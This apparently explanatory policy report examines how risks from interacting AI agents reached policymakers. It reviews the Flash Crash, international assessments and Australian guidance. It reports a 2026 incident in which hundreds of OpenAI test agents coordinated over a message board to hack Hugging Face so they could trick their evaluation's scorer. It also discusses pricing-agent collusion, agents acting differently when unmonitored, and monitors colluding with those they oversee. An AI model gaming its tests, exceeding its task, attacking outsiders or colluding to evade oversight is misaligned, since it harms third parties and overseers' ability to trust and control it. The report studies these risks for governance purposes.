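A citation shows that the writers knew of a work and wanted readers to connect it with their own, but not that the work changed their minds, because people also cite work to support decisions they have already made. Nugteren's brief is linked to both Hammond and colleagues and the January 2026 article because it cites them, but it is advice to officials, not an official text.

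Shared wording is weaker evidence of borrowing unless the words are unusual. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns of "multi-agent security" problems and "secret collusion". Hammond and colleagues use the first term for one of their seven risk factors, but the second was already in the title of a 2024 paper by Motwani and colleagues, so the agency could have taken it from there. Use of the full division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion would be stronger evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises a Chinese standards report that gives no hint of borrowing, since its categories are spreading hallucinations, deadlock between agents and overloaded resources.

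Shared authors or participants show that someone had an opportunity to make the argument. Elham Tabassi, who directs work on AI at Brookings, commented on drafts of the foundation's memo. She is also listed as a participant in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the digital edition of the Singapore text. That edition has a passage on the stability of multi-agent systems, but the list does not show who wrote it or whether Tabassi discussed it.

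The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already mentioned risks from interacting agents when Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz praised it in August 2025, so their article cannot be the reason. The code came after the February 2025 report, but companies were also releasing more agents by then and officials could have noticed the risk themselves, so the timing doesn't establish that the report influenced the code.

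Comparing drafts from before and after a submission would be more convincing than any of these traces alone. The foundation commented on the Commission's draft guidance on incidents. If the final version covers harm from interactions between systems, in wording close to the foundation's and unlike any other respondent's, that would be good evidence that the submission influenced it.

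## Which incidents have been used to explain the risk to policymakers?

Advocates have pointed policymakers to a handful of incidents as precedents for harm from interacting agents, from a stock market crash in 2010 to a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. The incidents vary a lot in how well they support the argument, and it helps to ask the same questions of each. Did the harm need interaction between systems, or could one system have caused it in much the same way? Were the systems AI agents or simpler programs? And what have people cited the incident to prove?

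### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the findings.

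Much of the story concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The timeline below, in New York time, combines passages from the staff report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, with those in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

- **2:32 p.m.** The market is already volatile and buyers are becoming scarce. A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
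- **The next few minutes.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, absorb some of the contracts. Other traders buy E-minis and sell shares at the same time, which carries the pressure into the stock market.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders are now selling too, and the price falls by about 3%.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, rapidly passing many of them back and forth, but add only about 200 to their holdings.
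- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the E-mini's price steadies and begins to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** Many individual shares and funds keep falling. More than 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.
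- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop.

The program's 9% rule slowed its selling when the market was quiet, but it assumed that high trading volume meant there were plenty of buyers. *What caused the flash crash* (The Economist, 2010) explained that the program sped up when high-frequency traders began selling and pushed volume up. At a rate of 9%, the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds would have required the program to sell about 2,430 more, while the high-frequency traders had bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. A tester who ran the program against a recording of an ordinary day would probably have missed this problem, because recorded trades do not change in response to the program's sales.

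The interaction mattered, but it is harder to say how much. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". A survey quoted in a set of slides, also titled *The Flash Crash*, found that over 80% of American retail financial advisers attributed the day's volatility mainly to reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Together with other short-term traders, their net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. A person selling that many contracts quickly might also have caused a sharp fall.

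None of the programs was an AI agent in the modern sense. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the crash to show that many rapid interactions, rather than a single event, can cause an incident, and it supports that claim well. Their figure for the fall, nearly a trillion dollars, is less certain, as Korsmo (2014) puts it at more than $500 billion in less than five minutes. Most of the loss was temporary.

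The crash is most useful as a precedent for regulators acting before the causes of an incident are settled. In June 2010, about a month after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of trading halts for single stocks, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. When its staff's final report on the causes came out that autumn, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that it reaffirmed the importance of steps the agency had already taken, as ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported.

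On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved two lasting changes, each starting with a one-year trial. Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012) tie both directly to the crash in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*. The first change set a moving price band for each stock. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* explains that every trading centre had to adopt procedures to prevent trades outside the band and to honour any pause. The second made market-wide halts shorter and easier to trigger, according to the law firm Orrick.

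These rules count as a duty on the four-step scale. They apply to the interaction itself, so an exchange doesn't have to work out whose program is at fault before it stops trading. But regulators had advantages they would lack with AI agents on the open web. Trading took place on venues they already supervised, a sudden price move was easy to detect, and a short pause did little damage.

### The Hugging Face incident of 2026

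In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

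On 8 July OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Agents looking for ways to cheat on these tasks discovered that others were running at the same time, and one set up a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents often split up the work it gave them and passed parts to others.

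The investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also said they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

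War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns against reading such behaviour as loyalty or fear of death, and notes that some agents refused to take part. Some of the teamwork also has a more ordinary explanation. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to pursue goals together.

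The scale of the incident took weeks to become public. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its internal models had helped to compromise Hugging Face. Reports published in August revealed that hundreds of agents had cooperated. OpenAI's investigation also found that agents had been leaving one another notes during training as early as May.

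Even the August findings have limits. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because there was too much material to read by hand in the time available. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

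The harm probably required interaction between agents, at least on this scale. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved several of the group's results alone. Unlike the programs in the Flash Crash, these agents were built on language models. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues had no real incident involving such agents. The episode also meets that report's definition of collusion, because the agents' cooperation harmed an outside company and undermined the test they were in.

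The incident is a much worse example of cross-provider interaction. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes the agents as "one population with one owner" and contrasts them with agents that belong to different people and negotiate with one another. OpenAI could stop every agent and read every transcript. An advocate can still use the incident to make the narrower point that if one company needed weeks and outside help to understand its own agents, several companies that each held part of the records would find it harder.

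People have cited the incident to support many different causes. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, David Krueger, whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, uses it to illustrate how agents could defy their developers. War on the Rocks draws a lesson about military command. *‘They hallucinate, they lie’* (Wright, 2026) reports that the incident prompted calls for regulation in Canada, although the country's AI minister replied that the concern was not new. The UN's scientific panel on AI and American officials have also responded to it.

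Some accounts of the incident contain errors. CBS News and Wright both say there were about 1,200 attackers, but that is the number of agents that used the message board. Wright also quotes a technology commentator who says that nobody's systems are "really being broken into", but the investigators describe agents moving through Hugging Face's infrastructure.

### Espionage, propaganda and Moltbook

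Two other examples, both from Fernández Ashman and colleagues, illustrate the risk from interacting agents less well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked attacker had used its model Claude in a campaign against critical industries. The attacker broke the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own and did not tell Claude what they were for.

Claude acted as an AI agent, but the person who divided up the work supplied the plan. Even if many copies of Claude worked at once, the danger came from one attacker's intentions, much as when a person combined two models in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mainly use the campaign to show that harm can build up over many small steps, none of which would clearly count as a reportable incident. The point about reporting is fair, but it applies equally to a campaign that uses a single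 agent.

The other example is Pravda, a Russian network that spread pro-Kremlin narratives, which several AI models then repeated as legitimate information. Fernández Ashman and colleagues present this as a case of multi-agent interaction, but propaganda can reach a model through ordinary web pages without agents interacting. ScienceBlog describes operations that publish hundreds of identical articles on obscure websites so that future models will learn from them. This would work even if only one AI model existed, so Pravda does not meet the standard that Hammond and colleagues set for multi-agent risks.

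ScienceBlog also describes a possible future campaign that would be a better example of risk from interacting agents. Thousands of agents with lasting false identities would coordinate propaganda and test which lies spread. Officials may well need to prepare for such a campaign, but Pravda isn't evidence that one has happened.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted attention early in 2026, brings together agents that belong to many different people, which the Hugging Face incident did not, but their gathering there is not in itself an incident. To use Moltbook as evidence of harm, an advocate would have to show that the agents' dealings with one another had hurt somebody. A leak of users' data would not show this, because it would be an ordinary security failure. A sinister post would prove little unless someone could show that an agent had written it without a person telling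 it to.

### Is it wise to argue from incidents?

Incidents are useful to advocates because they are quicker to explain than experiments with simulated agents and harder to dismiss as artificial. A minister can grasp the Hugging Face attack in a minute. Mother Jones reported that this attack and similar, smaller incidents had sped up the debate about AI risks from San Francisco to Washington. The Flash Crash shows that incidents can also lead to new rules, sometimes before regulators fully understand what happened.

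But officials may draw a different lesson from the one the advocate intended. A break-in looks like a security problem, so the natural response is to improve security. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring and slowed some research after the attack. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

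Security fixes would still have helped here, because OpenAI's agents could not have organised an attack if the company had kept them apart. Isolation is of little use to businesses whose agents are supposed to talk to one another, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's. It would also sacrifice the benefits of agents working together. Understanding AI notes that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem.

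The incident strongly supports the advocates' proposal to monitor groups of agents, since the message board was active for days. It gives little support to shared agent IDs, which they also propose, because everyone involved in the investigation already knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

A focus on dramatic events can also draw attention away from slow harms. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay by Bariach with Harry Law (2026), describes a hypothetical fleet of a hundred fishing boats that receives a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the other ten keep going and bring home the catch. If this keeps happening, turning back puts captains at a greater disadvantage, and fewer will do it next time. AI agents could drift towards worse behaviour in the same way, without a crash or a break-in to report. German fuel prices, which advocates also cite, are closer to this pattern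 than to the Flash Crash.

One incident cannot show how common such failures are or where they will lead. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. She presented this as her personal view, and it depends on her forecast of very rapid AI progress. The joint investigation can support the claim that agents coordinated a serious attack without supporting that forecast.

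An advocate would therefore do better to cite two well-documented examples than a long list. The Flash Crash shows that authorities can make binding rules about interactions, and the Hugging Face incident shows that agents built on language models can coordinate to cause real harm. Adding Pravda would give a sceptical official an easy reason to doubt the other two.

### Can a database record an event with several causes?

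Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, could eventually provide the evidence that individual stories lack about how often incidents happen. A database need not assume that a single system is behind each incident, an assumption Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised. A record can name several systems, list contributing conditions and link to related records.

Getting the information is harder. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the Flash Crash using exchange data that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade and recorded the time to the nearest second. No comparable record exists for agents on the open web. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. When an incident involves several companies, each would have to agree to provide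 this access.

Records would also need to be updated as investigators learn more. A database entry based on OpenAI's July disclosure would have attributed the incident to an internal model and might have given the wrong motive. In August, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* looked back on that disclosure and described models that had searched Hugging Face for the answers to their tests. A count based on such entries would have included the most important multi-agent case so far among single-system failures.

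Even when the facts are known, incidents can be counted in different ways. An incident database could list the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or 700, depending on whether it counts events or participating agents. A sensible record would give both numbers, so that researchers could compare how often such events occur and how large they are.

Slow harms are the hardest to report as incidents, because they may have no date and no obvious victim to file a report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want users, academics and whistleblowers to be able to submit reports, which would help when a company doesn't notice a problem or keeps quiet about it. But a shopper who pays slightly too much each week because of two pricing agents is unlikely to know there is anything to report. A regulator would have to look for that kind of harm itself, by collecting prices regularly and checking them for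 the pattern.

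## What do international scientific assessments say about interacting agents?

The International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations scientific panel both recognise that AI agents can cause harm by interacting, but neither treats this as a separate major risk. The report covers it mainly as a reliability problem, while the UN panel presents coordination between agents as one factor in the loss of human control. A survey of 272 experts did include multi-agent risks as a separate category, which ranked outside the top five for severity.

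### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. It could not draw on the published text of Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks, which came out the following month. Two shorter updates followed. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), from October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), from November, covered safeguards and risk management. The October update's senior advisers included Nick Jennings and Sarvapali Ramchurn, who co-wrote a 2004 paper on trust in multi-agent systems, so the writers could consult people who knew the field.

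The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, discusses interacting agents mainly in its section on reliability:

| Part of the section | What it covers | Cites Hammond and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Errors that spread and grow as agents interact | No |
| Introduction | Miscoordination, conflict and "undesired collusion" | Yes |
| Table of documented failures | Failure to manage a shared resource | No |
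| Subsection on multi-agent systems | Errors that spread between agents, and similar agents that fail together | Yes |
| Updates | Standards for how agents communicate | No |
| Evidence gaps | Collusion and correlated failures | Yes |
| Mitigations | Monitoring of agents' dealings with one another | No |
| Challenges for policymakers | Liability when nobody can tell how a failure happened | No |

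The section cites Hammond and colleagues five times, and its introduction uses all three of their categories (miscoordination, conflict and collusion). This is much stronger evidence of their influence than the two phrases in ITU's report. The influence probably came through the published paper rather than personal contact. The Cooperative AI Foundation held its reception for Athens Roundtable speakers, including the edition's lead writer, in December 2025, and the edition covers evidence published before that month.

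After the introduction, however, the edition barely mentions collusion. Its table of failures has a row for "miscoordination and conflict" but none for collusion. The only example in that row is the experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language-model agents often exhausted a shared resource. The edition labels the failures in the table "documented", but this one happened in a simulation, while others, such as a chatbot inventing a discount for bereaved airline passengers, affected real customers.

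The subsection on multi-agent systems is a single paragraph of about 125 words. It first mentions coordination failures and conflict but explains neither. It then describes how one agent's error can pass to the next, and how agents that share a model or a tool may all fail in the same way, a point it takes from Gradient Institute's 2025 study. Its example is a literature review in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. One company would normally run all of these agents, so the example doesn't show policymakers what can go wrong between agents from different providers.

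The introduction states without qualification that multi-agent systems "introduce" collusion as a failure mode. The discussion of evidence gaps is more cautious, stating that "some researchers have raised concerns" about collusion and that evidence remains limited. The second version is a fairer summary of what researchers knew at the time.

The edition places the subject under reliability, which is also a poor fit for failures in which someone gains at another's expense. It defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. By that definition, two pricing agents that collude to raise their owners' profits are reliable, and so is an agent that wins a damaging conflict on its owner's behalf. The definition does suit miscoordination and spreading errors, which nobody wants.

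These would have fit better in the edition's chapter on systemic risks, which covers risks from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Its two topics are jobs and human autonomy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most advanced models.) The choice of chapter affects which remedies a reader considers. For unreliable systems, the edition suggests better training, access to accurate information and trials in limited environments. These measures could reduce errors but would do little about pricing agents that work exactly as their owners hoped.

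The section on loss of control, which covers scenarios involving "one or more" AI systems, could also have discussed interacting agents. It describes research on using some AI systems to oversee others. Hammond and colleagues warn that the overseeing systems might collude with those they oversee, but the section does not discuss this possibility.

### How a topic gets into the report

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and by organisations such as the EU and the OECD. Reviewers from universities, companies, governments and civil society also commented. The edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, especially those where much remains uncertain. Advocates can therefore get a topic included either by publishing research that the writers can cite or by persuading a writer, adviser or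 reviewer. Interacting agents fit the criteria well because they are new and poorly understood.

Being included in the report has limited effects because the report makes no policy recommendations. It therefore cannot move beyond "mention" on the four-step scale, however much space it gives to interacting agents. It lists challenges for policymakers, including deciding who should be liable when several agents contribute to a harm. The edition leaves that decision to governments.

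A mention in the report also does not commit the countries that back it. The *Second Key Update* carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or of its own chair and writers. An advocate can fairly tell a minister that an international group of experts has named collusion between agents as a risk, but not that 30 governments have agreed that it is one.

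### The UN panel and the Hugging Face attack

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist and member states make the appointments, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) explain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree, and its reports feed into a UN dialogue on how to govern AI.

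The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a Preliminary Report on 1 July, ahead of its first comprehensive report in 2027. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the panel's warning that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This warning is about whether agents follow people's instructions, and would apply equally to an agent working alone.

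On 21 September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief about an attack on Hugging Face by many OpenAI agents. The panel wrote that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The agents coordinated across separate test runs through a software tool that was not meant for communication, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief describes risk from interacting agents more concretely than anything in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

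The panel treats coordination as one factor among several, not as a distinct risk. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the panel named coordination, the pursuit of unauthorised goals and attacks on another company's systems as factors that together had serious consequences. The panel's overall subject is loss of control, which it defines as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

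Nearly the same three conditions appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio also chairs that report, which explains the overlap. The conditions partly cover coordination, since the agents' message board was part of their environment and a group may have capabilities that its members lack. But a company could check one agent's goals, abilities and permissions, find each acceptable, and still not know what a thousand copies would do once they could talk to one another. Asking separately about interaction would make that gap harder to overlook.

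In its brief, the panel improves on the safety report in one respect by distinguishing misalignment from ordinary mistakes. Mistakes become rarer as a system gets more competent, but a misaligned system that gets better at planning may just get better at pursuing the wrong goal. Hammond and colleagues expected something similar of conflict and collusion. The distinction explains why agents that cooperate skilfully in an attack don't fit well in a section on reliability.

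Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief for a different reason in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel blamed the model when it should have looked harder at the company's failure of oversight. They worry that this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from established liability rules. Their criticism has some merit, since OpenAI gave some agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them isolated. But the panel also addressed the company's part. In its press release, it describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and in the brief it identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

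Both sides of this dispute give little weight to interaction between agents. One looks for the cause in how OpenAI trained its model, and the other in how OpenAI managed its systems. Yet Wijk and colleagues judged that one agent alone would probably not have achieved several of the things the group of agents did. A company could improve its training and security and still need to know how its agents behave together.

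The panel's press release comes closest to addressing the wider problem when it warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. It adds that safety may now concern the shared security of states as well as each company's management. Panel member Qinghua Lu called for "system-level assurance", which would cover both the AI and the system around it. Neither statement gives guidance on interaction, such as a recommendation to test agents from different companies together.

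UN Secretary-General António Guterres strongly supported the panel. On the day the brief was released, 22 countries also adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, insight and control, though the brief is unlikely to have prompted it so quickly. The news agency dpa-AFX reported a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution might one day examine interactions between agents. Keeping each agent under its own user's control would not stop two users' agents from harming a third person.

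### Where 272 experts ranked multi-agent risks

Unlike the safety report and the UN panel, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a common scale to rank all the risks it describes. The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The method is meant to clear up misunderstandings while reducing the influence of famous participants.

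The study had three rounds in late 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Experts rated 24 risks over the next five years on a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts considered one scenario in which current practices continue and another in which organisations and governments take pragmatic measures to reduce the risks.

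The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information as the five most severe risks if current practices continue. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for first, each with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. "Competitive dynamics" refers to AI developers or states that race one another and cut corners on safety, not to interactions between AI agents.

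Multi-agent risks were therefore no higher than sixth for severity. With pragmatic measures in place, experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe was above 5% for each of the 24 risks, but above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate was between roughly 5% and 10%.

These numbers are averages of experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, and the researchers warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The financial threshold is especially hard to apply to fast markets, where losses can reverse quickly. The Flash Crash of 2010 wiped out well over $100 billion, but most of it came back within the hour. An expert who counted such temporary losses would give interacting agents a much higher chance of catastrophe than one who counted only lasting damage.

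The study's categories also affect the ranking. Its dangerous capabilities category covers AI systems that cause mass harm through skills such as deception and hacking, whether because of misuse, misalignment or accident. An expert who imagined a larger version of the Hugging Face attack could reasonably have counted it there. The low rank of multi-agent risks may thus partly reflect the view, which one participant expressed, that interaction is a catalyst for other risks.

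The experts answered before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds. The panel of 272 also included two people who have made the case for multi-agent risks, Chandler Smith and The Anh Han, who co-wrote both this study and the 2025 report. Two people cannot have moved the averages much. If anything, their presence makes it harder to dismiss the modest ranking by saying the experts had never heard the argument.

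### Where the assessments agree and what they leave open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel agree that safeguards have to cover more than the model. The report discusses monitoring how agents interact with tools and with one another, and the panel wants assurance for the whole system around the AI. Both also say that agents pose greater risks than chatbots because they act with less human involvement. Bengio has a leading role in both, so their agreement is not fully independent.

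The assessments seem to disagree about how close loss of control is. In February the report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for it and could not yet operate autonomously for long periods. Seven months later the panel announced that all the conditions for it were present. Part of the difference comes from new evidence, because by then hundreds of agents had kept up an attack for days. The rest comes from how each defines the term. The report uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI did regain control, so the attack does not meet that definition. It comes much closer to the panel's, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel does not predict that severe loss of control will happen.

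No one yet knows how often harmful interactions occur. The report notes that some failures may appear only in real use, which would make testing before release unreliable. Researchers have studied multi-agent systems in conventional software for decades, but the report says it is unclear how much of that work applies to agents built on language models.

It is also unclear whether investigators will be able to trace a failure to its source. According to the report, researchers are still working on ways to record interactions between agents automatically. The panel raises the harder question of whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. If several agents can do this together, a log that relies on each agent to report its own actions honestly would be of little use.

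## What have AI safety institutes and regulators published?

Australia and Singapore have published detailed advice on interacting agents, and Britain and China have produced related work. None of these texts creates a legal duty. Most of their practical advice is about agents that make mistakes together, and much less is about agents that collude.

### Australia: agents inside one organisation

The Australian government has supported two studies by Gradient Institute. The earlier one, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, came out in July 2025 and covers agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. When someone joins a company, for example, its HR agent may have to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and pay. Gradient Institute identified six ways in which such a system can fail:

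- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake spreads to others and grows.
- Communication failures: agents misread a message, lose information or get stuck in a loop of conversation.
- Monoculture collapse: agents that share similar models all fail on the same input.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors when they should be checking them.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants.
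- Mixed motives: each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the organisation as a whole does worse.

Most of these are forms of miscoordination. Mixed motives can produce conflict even within one company, but the list omits collusion. Gradient Institute concentrated on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because it thought most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough. That focus was reasonable in mid-2025 but looks less so since the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents run by one company cooperated against another.

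The study advises organisations to estimate the likelihood of each failure in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to more real use. It leaves each organisation to assess the severity of failures and choose remedies, since both depend on what the agents do. Gradient Institute calls the study a toolkit rather than a prescription. It counts as support for guidance on the four-step scale, as does the study that followed it.

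### Australia: agents from different organisations

In August 2026 Reid and colleagues extended the work to agents that belong to different organisations. For each of their three tiers of shared governance, they ask who can apply each control.

| Tier | Example of a failure | Examples of controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | An invented fact spreads from agent to agent | Fixed message formats, a check of the final result | The organisation |
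| Federated governance: several organisations follow shared rules | Pricing agents collude | Joint tests, a shared log, monitoring of the whole market | Each organisation, and whoever sets the rules or runs the marketplace |
| Open environments: no one is in charge | One agent poses as many | Narrow permissions, IDs tied to real people | The organisation can limit its own agent, but nobody can make others adopt IDs |

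Reid and colleagues describe an incident in a public experiment in which an invented fact spread between AI agents. One agent imagined that a contact list existed and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should contain 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and had become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

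An organisation that runs every agent can check the group's final output against the original request, save copies of earlier work so that it can go back to a point before the error, and require agents to label unverified information. It can also make agents exchange forms with required fields instead of free text. A required field for the departure city would have stopped the booking agent in the earlier example from guessing the wrong airport.

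An agent added to check another agent's work can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different developers should still help, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Reid and colleagues also suggest hiding the agents' answers from one another until each has answered, so that later agents don't just follow the first.

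When agents from different organisations interact under shared rules, some controls have to go into a contract and others into the software that everyone uses. The contract can define terms such as "deadline", which might mean the day of dispatch to a seller's agent and the day of delivery to a buyer's. The software can make both agents restate the terms before they commit, then hold the deal for a cooling-off period. Each organisation can also sign its part of a shared log. A signature stops the organisation from later disowning its account, though it doesn't prove that an action took place.

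Shared resources need limits that apply to everyone, because a company that restrains only its own agents leaves more for its competitors. Reid and colleagues therefore favour quotas, prices or automatic slowdowns that the shared system imposes on all agents.

Collusion is harder to address because the companies best placed to detect it also profit from it. They can read their agents' written reasoning for signs of coordination, or run what Reid and colleagues call a honeypot evaluation, in which a tester tells an agent in some runs that nobody is monitoring it, changes nothing else, and checks whether its behaviour differs. The study proposes that the shared rules require these checks and that the marketplace watch for prices that move together.

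This plan has two weaknesses. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents not to show signs of collusion may teach them to hide it. The study also leaves out cases where people break the rules they agreed to. In its worked example, sellers who find collusive reasoning in their agents' records report it to the marketplace and withdraw the agents. But a seller who profits from the collusion may prefer to say nothing. The marketplace can still watch prices from outside, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it may gain from high prices too. Shared rules against collusion therefore probably need an outside authority to enforce them.

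Reid and colleagues see two options for an organisation whose agent operates on the open web, where no shared rules exist. It can restrict the agent to a few harmless actions and treat every other agent as a possible attacker, or it can deploy a more capable agent that deals only with others that follow the same voluntary standards. The first option is safer but makes the agent less useful, and the infrastructure needed for the second is mostly immature.

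Identity is the clearest example. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers under many names and uses them to vouch for one another, so that it looks to a stranger like a well-reviewed business with many satisfied partners. Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows how easy extra identities can be to create. Security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on the site to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Many of those agents may have been harmless, but a reputation system that counted each as an independent reviewer would be easy to fool.

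Tying every agent's ID to a verified person would let others discount reviews that all come from the same source. Technical standards for such IDs exist, but no widely trusted body issues the IDs. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates almost universal.

### Where no organisation's controls reach

Some gaps would remain even if every company did all it could. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody currently has the standing or the means to:

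- issue and withdraw IDs for agents across the open web
- halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms
- watch the whole population of agents for groups that are gaining unusual influence

Halting agents across platforms also raises legal questions. Reid and colleagues point out that it is unclear what protection an operator would have if a business sued over the interruption. Legislators would have to decide who may order a halt and who pays if the alarm was false.

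Reid and colleagues leave these legal questions to lawyers and regulators and state that they make no policy recommendations. They come close to making one on identity, though, when they suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise it. They add that no such body has done so.

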